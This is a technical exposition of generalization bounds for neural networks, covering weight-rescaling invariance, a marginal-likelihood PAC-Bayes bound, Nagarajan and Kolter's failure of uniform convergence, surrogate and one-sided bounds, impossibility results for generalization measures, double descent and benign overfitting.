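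Building on earlier work by Zhiyuan Li and Sanjeev Arora, Zhang and Louis extended this to training with momentum and weight decay. They proved that a fixed learning rate η₀ gives exactly the same function at every step t as the learning rate η₀·α^(−2t−1), for suitable values of α below 1 and a matching weight decay schedule. The weights in the second run are α^(−t) times as large. With α = 0.9995, which the theorem permits at common settings, they are about 22,000 times as large after 20,000 steps.

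In an experiment with a fully connected network on MNIST, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude as the schedule became steeper, while the test error barely changed. An explanation of the test error cannot depend on a quantity that we can change freely without changing the network's answers.

This argument counts against measures that use the raw weights, but it does not rule out measures that first bring the weights to a standard scale. Jiang and colleagues, for example, merged the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights before computing their measures, because earlier work had shown that sharpness is easy to manipulate by rewriting the weights.

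One objection to the audit is that a measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, learning rate and batch size, since these affect which function training finds and how well it generalises. Zhang and Louis agree, and say they object only to measures that change a great deal while the test error and the predictions stay almost the same. The rescaling experiment meets this condition exactly. The path-norm curves meet it less well, because they show only that the test errors were close.

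Zhang and Louis's results give some support to the objection that the failures come from crude versions of the measures and that normalised versions would be stable. The PAC-Bayes measure that allows for the size of each weight varied by 9 per cent, while the standard version varied by 68 per cent. However, they tested several normalised versions and still found reversals.

### A bound that counts functions instead of weights

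Putting the prior on functions avoids the trouble with rescaling. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) derived a PAC-Bayes bound of this kind for binary classification, called the marginal-likelihood bound.

The prior probability π(f) of a function f is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f without any training, so it does not depend on the data. The marginal likelihood E is the probability that a function drawn from π gets all n training labels right. The posterior ρ keeps only the functions that do so, in their original proportions, which gives each one probability π(f)/E. The divergence between ρ and π is ln(1/E).

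The bound follows in four steps:

1. A function with test error ε gets n independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Give it a score of (1 − ε)⁻ⁿ if it gets them all right and a score of 0 otherwise. Its average score over all possible training sets is then 1.
2. The average score is therefore at most 1 if we also average over functions drawn from π. By Markov's inequality, the average over π exceeds 1/δ for at most a share δ of training sets.
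3. Only functions without training errors have a score above 0, and their total probability under π is E. Their average score under ρ is therefore at most 1/(δE).
4. By Markov's inequality again, a function drawn from ρ has a score above 1/(δ²E) with probability at most δ.

Taking logarithms gives

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ ( ln 1/E + 2 ln 1/δ ) / n

The published version has an extra ln n in the numerator and n − 1 in the denominator, which makes little difference when n is large. With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and E = e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the test error is at most 9.6 per cent.

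The bound depends on the data through E. If the labels follow a pattern that untrained networks often produce, E is relatively large and the bound is small. If the labels are random, all 2ⁿ ways to label the examples are equally likely and their prior probabilities add up to 1, so ln 1/E is on average at least n·ln 2. The bound is then at least 50 per cent, which is the true error on random labels.

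Researchers cannot find E by drawing random networks until one fits thousands of labels, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that describes the outputs of a network with random weights in the limit of infinite width. The computed number is therefore less rigorous than the theorem, and Valle-Pérez and Louis call the evidence on rigour promising but not conclusive.

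The bound was tested in more than 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures, five image data sets and a range of training set sizes. It was non-vacuous and followed the test error across all three. A network's test error often falls as a power of the training set size, with an exponent that depends mainly on the data set, and the bound could estimate that exponent. By contrast, a bound that uses the VC dimension shrinks at the same rate for every data set.

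In the 2025 audit, the marginal-likelihood bound correctly ranked two-category versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by test error, and it rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. Zhang and Louis also shuffled the pixels of MNIST pictures. Shuffling every picture in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but it harms a convolutional one. Shuffling the training and test pictures independently destroys the information that both networks need.

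| Network | Pixels | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original, or all shuffled in the same way | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Shuffled independently | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | All shuffled in the same way | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Shuffled independently | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The ranges come from changing the optimiser and the stopping rule. The bound did not change with these choices, but the path norm of ResNet-50 varied from 0.016 to 3,375 in the same experiment.

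This stability comes partly from how the bound is constructed. The bound depends on the architecture and the training data but not on the trained network, so it is the same for any optimiser, learning rate, batch size or training time. It also leaves out feature learning, the process by which a network's inner layers adapt to the task, because the Gaussian process fixes in advance how similar any two pictures are. The approximation may be badly wrong where feature learning greatly affects the error. The bound does not depend on the network's width either, so of the seven settings that Jiang and colleagues varied, it could respond only to depth.

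A critic could therefore say that the bound describes how well a Gaussian process would do, and that real networks happen to do about as well on these data sets. Zhang and Louis largely accept this. They use the bound as a standard of comparison, not as a full theory, and recommend repeating the audit on tasks where feature learning matters. Like other PAC-Bayes bounds, this one covers a function drawn at random from ρ. It extends to a network trained by SGD only if SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that ρ assigns them.

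## Can any uniform-convergence bound pass these tests?

Nagarajan and Kolter found on MNIST that norm-based bounds can grow with the training set while the test error falls. They also proved that in some settings even the best two-sided uniform-convergence bound is nearly vacuous, although the classifier's test error is tiny. A two-sided bound limits the difference between test error and training error in both directions. Most of the bounds described so far are two-sided or come from two-sided proofs.

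### The tightest possible bound

A uniform-convergence bound covers every function in some set, and a smaller set allows a smaller bound. The random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues shows that the set of all functions a large network can compute is too big to give a useful bound. The obvious fix is to leave out the functions that training never produces on the data of interest. Nagarajan and Kolter left out as many as possible, keeping only the classifiers that the training algorithm outputs.

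Their definition starts from a known data distribution, a training algorithm, a number of examples n and a failure probability δ. It has four steps:

1. Discard some of the possible training sets, with a total probability of at most δ.
2. Train on each remaining training set and collect the resulting classifiers.
3. For every classifier in the collection and every remaining training set, find the difference between the classifier's test error and its error on that set.
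4. Take the largest of these differences.

The tightest bound is the smallest number that step 4 can give across all choices in step 1. Nobody can compute it for photographs, because nobody knows their distribution. It is still useful because no valid two-sided bound that gives all the classifiers one common limit can be smaller.

Step 3 compares each classifier with training sets other than its own. These comparisons make the bound fail.

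### A linear classifier with a million noisy inputs

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers. The labels +1 and −1 are equally likely. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a very large number of noise coordinates, say a million. For an example with label y, the signal coordinates are 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are normal with mean zero and variance 32/1,000,000, independent of each other and of the label. With n = 1,000, the signal part of an input is about 90 times shorter than the noise part.

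The classifier computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and predicts the label from its sign. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes a single gradient step, which sets the weight vector to the sum of the 1,000 training inputs, each multiplied by its label. This multiplication makes the signals all point the same way, so they add up to 2n·u. The noise vectors point in random directions and mostly cancel, but their sum still has a small component along each one.

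We can now work out the score of any point, multiplied by its label so that a positive number means a correct answer. It has three parts:

- The signal contributes 2n·u times 2u, which is 4n/n = 4.
- If the point was in the training set, its own noise vector is part of the weights. Multiplying that vector by itself gives its squared length, which is very close to 32.
- The noise of the other training points contributes 1,000 random products, each typically about 0.03 in size. Their sum is typically about 1, with either sign.

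| Point | Signal | Own noise | Other points' noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 4 | 32 | ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Fresh point | 4 | none | ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training point with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The training error is zero. The test error is about 0.004 per cent, because the classifier gets a fresh point wrong only if the random part falls below −4.

The third row describes a data set made by reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set and leaving the signals and labels unchanged. The classifier gets all 1,000 of these points wrong.

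### Why we cannot discard the reversed data

A reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original, because a normal random number with mean zero is as likely to be positive as negative. Step 1 therefore doesn't allow us to discard the reversed data set as unlikely.

With δ = 0.05, a randomly drawn training set has at most a 5 per cent chance of being discarded. So does its reversed version, which has the same distribution. So in at least 90 per cent of draws, neither is discarded. In nearly all of these draws, the trained classifier has a test error of about 0.004 per cent and an error of 100 per cent on the reversed data. The largest difference in step 4 is then at least 99.996 percentage points. To avoid this, we would have to discard one set from nearly every pair, or about half of all possible training sets.

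The general theorem covers any small ε and any δ up to 1/4. If there are enough noise coordinates, the generalisation gap is at most ε and the tightest uniform-convergence bound is at least 1 − ε. The number of noise coordinates must exceed n by a factor that grows only logarithmically as ε and δ shrink.

As in the coin example, Hoeffding's inequality still holds for each classifier individually, and the reversed data set is one of the trained classifier's unlucky data sets. But nearly every data set is unlucky for some classifier in the collection, and uniform convergence requires discarding the same data sets for every classifier.

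The theorem concerns particular constructed settings, so it is narrower than the general claim in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*. It is also more surprising, because the bound can fail even when every classifier in the collection has a tiny test error.

Giving each classifier its own penalty does not help. In the countable-hypothesis bound, for example, the penalty depends only on the classifier and n, so it is the same for the original and reversed data. A two-sided version of the bound, which differs only in a small logarithmic term, must also hold on the reversed data, where training and test error differ by almost 100 points. The penalty must therefore be almost 100 points on the original data too. This means that under any choice of weights P(f), a typical classifier from this example takes at least about 2,900 bits to describe, or nearly three bits per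 training example.

If we set the weights on the noise coordinates to zero, the classifier has only a few weights, a tiny test error and a small bound. As with the compressed networks described earlier, this bound does not apply to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that compression and added noise may work for real networks because they suppress the part that makes uniform convergence fail.

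PAC-Bayes bounds usually limit the error in one direction only, so they need separate treatment. Nagarajan and Kolter examined the two main ways of turning such a bound into a guarantee for a single fixed network, and showed that both reduce to two-sided uniform convergence. For one of them, their proof shows that the resulting bound is at least about 22 percentage points in the linear example, which is not vacuous but is thousands of times the true error.

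### Two spheres

The linear example has coordinates that are pure noise, and its training takes one step. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore looked for the same effect in a neural network trained in a more usual way. Their data were points in 1,000 dimensions, with one category spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1, both centred on the origin. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. They trained it by SGD on between 4,096 and 65,536 points, until it classified 99 per cent of them with a margin of at least 10.

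The test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Nagarajan and Kolter then altered each training set by moving every point straight outwards or inwards to the other sphere and switching its label. The altered set has the same distribution as the original, because the points are spread evenly over both spheres. The network got every altered point wrong, even when there were more than 60,000 of them. The rest of the argument is the same as in the linear example, so every two-sided uniform-convergence bound is nearly vacuous here too. The errors on the altered points were measured rather than proved, although Nagarajan and Kolter also proved a version for an infinitely wide network with a different type of unit.

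Pictures of the decision boundary, the surface where the network's answer changes, suggest that it usually runs between the two spheres near randomly chosen points. They also suggest that it bulges near training points, so that the nearest part of the other sphere ends up on the wrong side. Fresh points almost never land in these bulges.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that over-parameterised networks in general learn decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but complicated on a very small one. The large-scale simplicity would produce the low test error, and the small-scale complications would make uniform convergence fail. They illustrate this with an artificial learner that returns the correct rule, except that it gives the wrong answer at the mirror image of each training input. If the inputs come from a symmetric continuous distribution, a fresh input has zero probability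 of being one of those points, so the test error is zero, but the tightest uniform-convergence bound is 100 per cent.

### Does the example resemble real training?

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the sphere result to a property of ReLU networks without biases (constants added inside the network). Doubling the input to such a network doubles its output, so the output's sign stays the same. A training point and its altered version lie on the same line from the origin, so the network classifies them the same way even though their labels differ. Adding a bias to the output lets the network separate the spheres.

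They analysed infinitely wide networks with a squared-error loss and spheres of radius 1 and 1.11. Training brings each point's score to its label, so a training point on the outer sphere has a score of −1. Moving it to the inner sphere divides the score by 1.11, giving −0.90, and adds 0.099·g, where g grows with the amount of training data and the size of the output bias. Its score should now be positive, which happens once g exceeds 9.1. For points that start on the inner sphere, the threshold is 10.1.

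As the training set grows, the network therefore gets none of the altered points right at first, then half of them if the categories are balanced, and then all of them. With unlimited data, g approaches about 19, well above both thresholds. In experiments, accuracy on the altered points jumped at the predicted training set sizes. Increasing the output bias produced the same jumps without extra data, including in an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

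Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to this data set, in which only the distance from the origin matters, and does not carry over directly to others. Nagarajan and Kolter had already reported some of this sensitivity. With an outer sphere of radius 2, the network classified both the test data and the altered data perfectly, and when there were too many examples for the size of the network, it misclassified fewer of the altered points. They argued informally that the boundary could still be complicated in such cases. In practice people prove bounds for many data distributions at once, and one of those distributions might place its spheres inside the bulges.

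The linear theorem does not depend on the spheres, but it is artificial in another way. Its test error rises with more training data, whereas real networks improve. With a million noise coordinates, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples raises the typical size of the random part of a fresh point's score from 1 to 3.2, and the test error from 0.004 per cent to about 11 per cent. Nagarajan and Kolter call this a minor artefact. They propose using more noise coordinates and a true boundary that the classifier has to estimate, so that the error falls as n grows.

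Extending the proof to photographs would require a way to turn a training set into an equally likely set of photographs, all of which the network gets wrong. Nagarajan and Kolter did not construct one. Adversarial examples, pictures with tiny changes designed to fool a network, qualify only if a whole set of them is as likely as a set of ordinary pictures. The theorem therefore establishes that low test error does not guarantee that a good uniform-convergence bound exists. It is still a conjecture that image classifiers lack such a bound. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that their results do not rule out uniform convergence for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

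### Bounding a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for a trained classifier and apply it to a related one, a surrogate. They split the generalisation gap of the trained classifier into three parts:

- the test error of the trained classifier minus that of the surrogate,
- the generalisation gap of the surrogate,
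- the training error of the surrogate minus that of the trained classifier.

The parts add up to the original gap for any surrogate. Only the surrogate's gap needs uniform convergence, and other methods can bound the other parts. A good surrogate fits the training data slightly worse than the trained classifier, but belongs to a set for which uniform convergence works.

One of their recipes is to keep part of the information in the training set, redraw the rest at random, and retrain. In the linear example, we can keep the signals and labels and redraw the noise. The original training points are then like fresh points to the surrogate, which gives them scores of 4 ± 1. Its error on them is therefore about 0.004 per cent, while the trained classifier's is zero. The two have the same average test error, because the new noise has the same distribution as the old. The surrogate's distribution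 doesn't depend on the original training set, so its own gap averages zero. The three parts are 0, 0 and 0.004 percentage points, which add up to the true average gap.

Negrea and colleagues did this type of analysis on an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. They also analysed linear regression with more features than examples, where the method picks the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. Its test error can approach σ², the variance of the label noise, which is the lowest test error any method can achieve. They proved that any uniform bound covering this method's output more than two thirds of the time must eventually exceed 1.5σ², so it cannot show that the test error approaches σ². Their surrogate is the smallest-weight fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels, and uniform convergence works for this surrogate.

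This reply shows that uniform convergence can be part of a correct explanation. It is less useful for obtaining guarantees, because building these surrogates requires knowing which part of the data is noise, and nobody knows this for a collection of photographs. In the regression case, the corrected version of the paper proves its bound under the same conditions as an earlier analysis by Peter Bartlett and colleagues, which did not mention uniform convergence. An earlier draft of the paper claimed weaker conditions, but Alexander Tsigler found an error in the proof.

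Bachmann and colleagues tested a different way of separating a network into a simple part and a noisy part. They used the infinitely wide network's kernel to split the network into components, and kept only the component that mattered most for the labels. That component classified the training and test points perfectly, but still got the altered points wrong when the training set was small.

### Bounds in one direction, and for exact fits only

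The linear classifier's error on the reversed data is far above its test error, but a user of the classifier worries about a test error far above the training error. A one-sided bound limits only how far the test error can exceed the training error, so the reversed data set does not violate it. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to one-sided bounds, but say it is hard to make any existing proof technique purely one-sided.

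For the classifiers in their example, a one-sided bound is trivially small because all of them have tiny test errors. But someone who already knows that the test errors are tiny doesn't need a bound. A useful one-sided bound must cover a set that we can describe without knowing the test errors, such as all linear functions whose weight vector is shorter than a given length.

Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro proposed a bound of this kind in 2020, for linear regression with more features than examples. They first showed that two-sided uniform convergence cannot prove that the smallest-weight fit approaches the best possible error in their problem, for any set of functions, even one that depends on the algorithm and the data distribution. They then restricted the guarantee to functions that fit the training data exactly. The reversed data set no longer undermines the guarantee,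 because the classifier gets everything wrong there and the guarantee does not cover that case.

In 2021 Frederic Koehler and the same three researchers proved a general bound of this type for normally distributed inputs. Its penalty depends on how far the set of functions extends, on average, in a random direction. For weight vectors of limited length, the bound recovers the earlier result of Bartlett and colleagues on when the smallest-weight fit does well. This type of uniform convergence therefore works in the setting where the two-sided version fails, but the result covers only linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

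Peter Bartlett and Philip Long proved another negative result, about bounds for the smallest-weight fit that depend only on the fitted function, n and δ. Under a mild condition, any valid bound of this type must sometimes stay above a fixed positive level while the excess error of the fit goes to zero. This is compatible with the bound of Koehler and colleagues, which also uses the distribution of the inputs.

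Another approach lets the set of functions depend on the training data, for example by including only the weights that the network passes through during one training run. A classifier trained on one data set then never has to be checked against another, so the reversed data are not a problem. But the set now depends on the same examples used to measure the training error, and the proof must limit this dependence. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) does so through stability, meaning how little the set changes when the data change slightly. For an image transformer and a network that processes graphs, the estimated bounds were typically about ten times the real worst-case gap, but below 100 per cent in most settings.

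### Limits on every bound that ignores the algorithm and the data

These replies leave open whether a completely different formula could work everywhere. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the test error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They proved that, for over-parameterised models, no bound that depends only on the training set, the trained function and the class of functions it came from can be uniformly tight. The result also covers bounds that don't come from uniform convergence.

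A thought experiment shows why. Suppose a network can shatter a collection of 100,000 pictures, so that some setting of its weights produces any yes-or-no labelling of them. We toss a coin for each picture to decide its true label, and draw 50,000 training examples at random from the collection. Consider two learners:

- The constant learner ignores the data and always returns the same function, which happens to be the true labelling. Its test error is zero.
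- The random learner picks one of the functions that fit the training examples, with equal chances. At least half of the pictures are missing from the training set, and it is wrong on about half of those, so its test error is at least about 25 per cent.

In both cases the training error is zero, and the returned function is a random labelling that agrees with the training set. The function and the training set have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so we cannot work out from them which learner produced the function. Any estimate of the test error computed from them must therefore be off by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of the learners. An upper bound that is valid for the random learner must be at least about 25 per cent, and it will usually be just as high for the constant learner, whose true error is zero.

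The general theorem applies when n is at most half the VC dimension d, and the unavoidable error is about (d − n)/(4d), which is one eighth at n = d/2. The theorem should apply to the networks that Dziugaite and Roy trained on MNIST, since their VC dimensions were probably well over twice the number of training examples.

The theorem is about the whole range of algorithms and distributions. As Gastpar and colleagues stress, it does not imply that any particular bound is loose for a network trained by SGD on photographs. A bound that gives short descriptions a small penalty can be tight for simple labellings and loose for nearly all others. This is consistent with the theorem, and so are the non-vacuous bounds on MNIST.

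They argue that the theorem covers most bounds in the literature, including those based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity, spectral norms, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of sharpness. They concede that others read it differently and could reasonably consider uniform tightness unimportant. That objection has some force, because an explanation of why real networks generalise has to hold for real data but not necessarily for coin-toss labels. In practice, the theorem still means that if a bound assumes nothing about the data or the algorithm, its tightness in any given case depends on something the bound leaves out.

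### What if the bound knows the algorithm?

The thought experiment assumes we don't know which learner produced the function, so it doesn't apply to a bound that uses a full description of the training algorithm. But Gastpar and colleagues found that an algorithm that learns some family of functions well can be impossible to assess, even for someone who knows exactly how it works.

Their main illustration uses parity functions. Each input is a string of d bits, and a parity function outputs whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. The learner has to find those positions. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a learner that picks the wrong one has an error of 50 per cent.

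With fewer than d examples, several parity functions fit the data. Suppose the learner returns a member of a particular subfamily whenever one fits. If the true function belongs to the subfamily, the learner often succeeds. If it lies outside, some member often still fits by chance, and the learner returns it, with zero training error and a test error of 50 per cent. The data look the same in both cases, so knowing the algorithm does not help in estimating the test error. For learners of this kind, any estimate of the test error is off by at least 25 percentage points at least 14 per cent of the time, averaged over the possible true functions.

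The corresponding problem with 11 categories is harder, because a wrong function is wrong on ten inputs out of eleven. Any estimate then misses the true error by 45 percentage points or more in over 40 per cent of cases. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss would miss half the time, so the best possible bound is only slightly better than guessing.

A learning algorithm can avoid the problem by using held-out examples to estimate its error, which leaves fewer examples for training. Neural networks can represent parity functions, and certain specially designed networks can learn some of them by SGD. Image classification is not obviously similar to learning parities, because labelled photographs don't usually fit an unrelated rule by accident.

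Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* that the problem extends beyond parity functions. For any function class with a large VC dimension d, and sample sizes n up to the order of √d, there is a subfamily that causes the same problem. If a learner always returns a member of this subfamily when one fits the data, any estimate of its test error is off by at least 25 percentage points at least one sixth of the time.

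They also proved that a tight bound exists for any algorithm that is sufficiently stable on the distributions considered, meaning that its loss hardly changes when we remove several training examples. The linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter shows how stability can succeed where uniform convergence fails. If we remove one training point and retrain, that point's score drops from about 36 to about 4, and the classifier still labels it correctly. Removing each point in turn and testing on it therefore gives an error close to zero, which is correct.

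Stability on a given distribution can differ between true and random labels, unlike uniform stability, which the random-label experiment ruled out as an explanation. Whether large image classifiers are stable enough for a tight bound remains open, and the small transformer that Göring and colleagues trained gives some reason for doubt, because it was very sensitive to missing data. It is also unknown what happens when n lies between √d and d, and whether a single quantity determines when a tight bound exists.

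*A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) extends this line of work beyond classifiers. The inputs a classifier gets wrong form a region that depends on the training data, so estimating the test error means estimating the probability of that region from the same data. The framework treats this as one case of estimating the probability of an event that depends on the data.

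If tight bounds need assumptions about the data, we have to state and justify them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with functions on the numbers 0 to 18, using arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose we have seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits and predicts that 0 goes to 0. The function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits, but predicts that 0 goes to 9. Each function belongs to a set of 361 similar functions, so a bound that counts functions gives both sets the same penalty. The second set looks contrived because we prefer simple rules, and the bound does not include that preference.

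Ebtekar and colleagues propose to justify such a preference by favouring computer programs that are short relative to the information the learner already has. They say it is still unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks, citing results from Nagarajan and Kolter and from Gastpar and colleagues on one side, and the non-vacuous PAC-Bayes and compression bounds on the other.

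## How should a bound depend on the size of the network?

When a bound's penalty grows with the square root of the number of parameters, a network with four times as many weights has twice the penalty. If real networks don't get worse in this way as they grow, a bound that matches experiment must either not depend on size or include another factor that outweighs that dependence.

### Test error in wider and wider networks

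Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, trained networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, at widths of up to 32,768 units. A network of 128 units, with about 395,000 parameters, was enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling in much wider networks, the largest of which had about 101 million parameters. They found the same pattern on the Street View House Numbers dataset and in ResNet-18 networks of different widths.

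Once the training error is zero, the generalisation gap equals the test error, so the gap was shrinking as these networks grew. Among networks too small to fit the data, the training error usually falls faster than the test error as width increases, so the gap widens. A penalty that rises with width therefore matches the trend in the gap only for small networks.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, introduced the term "double descent" for test error that falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model gets more parameters. In one experiment, they trained only the output weights of a model with fixed random features on 10,000 MNIST digits. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model could no longer classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below its lowest point before the peak.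 When they trained all the weights of a network with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits, the peak came at 50 hidden units, or about 40,000 parameters. This is ten times the number of digits because the network has ten outputs to fit for each digit.

By the same count, Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion parameters, which is more than many ImageNet networks have. This seems too high for classification, since the Inception network that fitted random ImageNet labels had far fewer parameters. A correct answer only requires the right category to have the highest score, whereas the count assumes that all 1,000 scores must match their targets.

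Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues therefore replaced the parameter count with the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly, which they call its effective model complexity. The tutorial *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) sets out their hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, raising the effective model complexity lowers the test error when the complexity is well below or well above n, but may raise or lower the error when it is close to n. Training for longer also raises the complexity, so double descent can appear during a single training run. The hypothesis is informal because it doesn't specify how far from n the complexity must be.

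*Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023) reports that making 10 or 20 per cent of the CIFAR-10 labels noisy raised the test-error peak of ResNet-18 networks and moved it to wider networks, because noisy labels are harder to fit.

### Why extra parameters can lower the error

Linear regression shows how this happens. Each example has P features, and the model predicts a number by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. With fewer features than examples, one set of weights fits best, but with more features than examples, infinitely many sets fit the training data exactly. Minimum-norm regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the same weights, because every step adds a combination of the training inputs to the weights.

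Extra features let a model fit the same data with smaller weights. If a linear model has to fit one example with the label 6, and every feature equals 1, then with one feature the weight must be 6, and its square is 36. With two features, the smallest solution has weights of 3 and 3, whose squares add up to 18. With six features, every weight is 1 and the squares add up to 6. Belkin and colleagues fitted a curve to ten points with 40 random features and again with 4,000, and the length of the weight vector, suitably scaled, fell from about 695 to 159. The second curve was visibly smoother.

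Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, worked out the test error of this method when n and P are both large. In the simplest case the features are independent with variance 1. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in the labels, S the sum of the squared true weights on the features the model has, and M the same sum for relevant features that it lacks. The missing features act as additional noise. The expected squared error on a new example is then

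for P < n: (σ² + M) + (σ² + M) · P/(n − P)

for P > n: (σ² + M) + (σ² + M) · n/(P − n) + S · (1 − n/P)

The first term is the error that would remain even with the best weights for the available features. The second is the error from fitting noise. It is infinite at P = n, where only one exact fit exists and it often needs enormous weights to match every noisy label. With more features, there are more exact fits, the smallest of them has smaller weights, and this error decreases. The third term is the error from the part of the signal that the method misses. The fitted weights are a combination of the n training inputs, so they lie in an n-dimensional subspace of a P-dimensional space, which captures on average only n/P of the squared length of the true weights.

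The table uses these formulas with σ² = 1 and S + M = 5, assuming that the missing features account for a fraction (1 + P/n)^−1.5 of the signal.

| P/n | Best possible with these features | Fitted noise | Lost signal | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.33 | 0.59 | 0 | 5.93 |
| 0.9 | 2.91 | 26.18 | 0 | 29.1 |
| 1.1 | 2.64 | 26.43 | 0.31 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 1.96 | 2.02 | 5.94 |
| 3.5 | 1.52 | 0.61 | 3.20 | 5.33 |
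| 10 | 1.14 | 0.13 | 4.38 | 5.64 |

The lowest error comes with 3.5 times as many parameters as examples. The gain is small, since always predicting zero gives an error of 6, and the error climbs back towards 6 as P grows further. Hastie and colleagues found that the best size always has fewer parameters than examples if the model has every relevant feature. The gain is larger when all the features are noisy measurements of the same few hidden quantities. Every new feature then adds information about those quantities, and the error can keep falling however many features there are. Zhao warns that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalise better.

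More data can also increase the error. If we keep the features from the row with P/n = 2 and add examples until P/n is 1.1, the error rises from 5.9 to about 22. Requiring a bound to fall as n grows is therefore reasonable only away from the threshold.

The peak also depends on the fitting method. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights. Hastie and colleagues showed that, with independent features, a well-chosen penalty gives a lower error than minimum-norm regression at every size. When the model lacks relevant features, tuned ridge regression does best near P = n, where the unpenalised fit is worst. A bound that depends only on P and n would give both methods the same value.

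### Fitting noise without much harm

"Benign overfitting" is the name for a perfect fit to noisy data that still predicts well. Peter Bartlett and colleagues, whose result on the smallest-weight fit came up earlier, showed in 2020 when this happens in linear regression. Suppose that k features vary a lot and carry the signal, while m others vary only slightly, all by the same amount. Up to constant factors, the extra error from fitting the noise is

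σ² · (k/n + n/m)

With 1,000 examples, 10 strong features and 100,000 weak ones, the extra error is 0.02σ². The fit reproduces each training example's noise by making tiny adjustments to the weights on a huge number of weak features, and on a new example those adjustments nearly cancel out. With only 2,000 weak features, the extra error is about 0.51σ². Fitting noise is therefore harmless only when there are far more parameters than examples and most of those parameters matter very little.

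Wilson uses the term more loosely, for any model that can fit pure noise but still generalises on structured data. He points out that a Gaussian process fitted to CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels behaves as the neural networks did in the random-label experiments.

### A bound that grows

Bounds based on parameter counting are the clearest example of growth with network size. The 32,768-unit network has 256 times as many parameters (P) as the 128-unit one. A penalty of √(P/n), which leaves out the depth and the logarithms, rises 16-fold, from 2.8 to 45, with n = 50,000 training images, while the real test error falls. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes the same objection to measuring complexity by the number of parameters.

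A better proof would not stop a VC bound from growing with P, because the VC dimension of these networks grows with P. But VC dimension is a property of the whole class of networks, and training produces only one of them.

Other bounds grow with width because of how they are proved. Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues' 2018 spectral-norm bound has an explicit factor of √h, which also rises 16-fold between these two widths. Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound has no such factor, but it was also larger for their wider networks.

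### A bound that stays flat

A bound can avoid depending on width if it uses the distance the weights move during training instead of their norm. Consider a network with one hidden layer of h units, whose output weights have a typical size of 1/√h. Suppose training has to change the output by a fixed amount, and each hidden unit's incoming weights move a distance δ in a helpful direction. Each unit then changes the output by about δ/√h, and all h units together change it by about √h·δ. So δ need only be about 1/√h, and the total distance, √(h·δ²), does not depend on h. The norm of the initial weights grows like √h, so a bound based on the norm would grow with width.

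Arora, Du and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound of this type. For a loss between 0 and 1 and training inputs of length 1, the main part of its penalty is

√( 2 · yᵀH⁻¹y / n )

Here y is the list of training labels and H is an n-by-n table of similarities between training inputs, calculated with the neural tangent kernel. The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y is an upper bound on the squared distance the weights move during training. It is small if inputs with high similarity in H tend to have similar labels.

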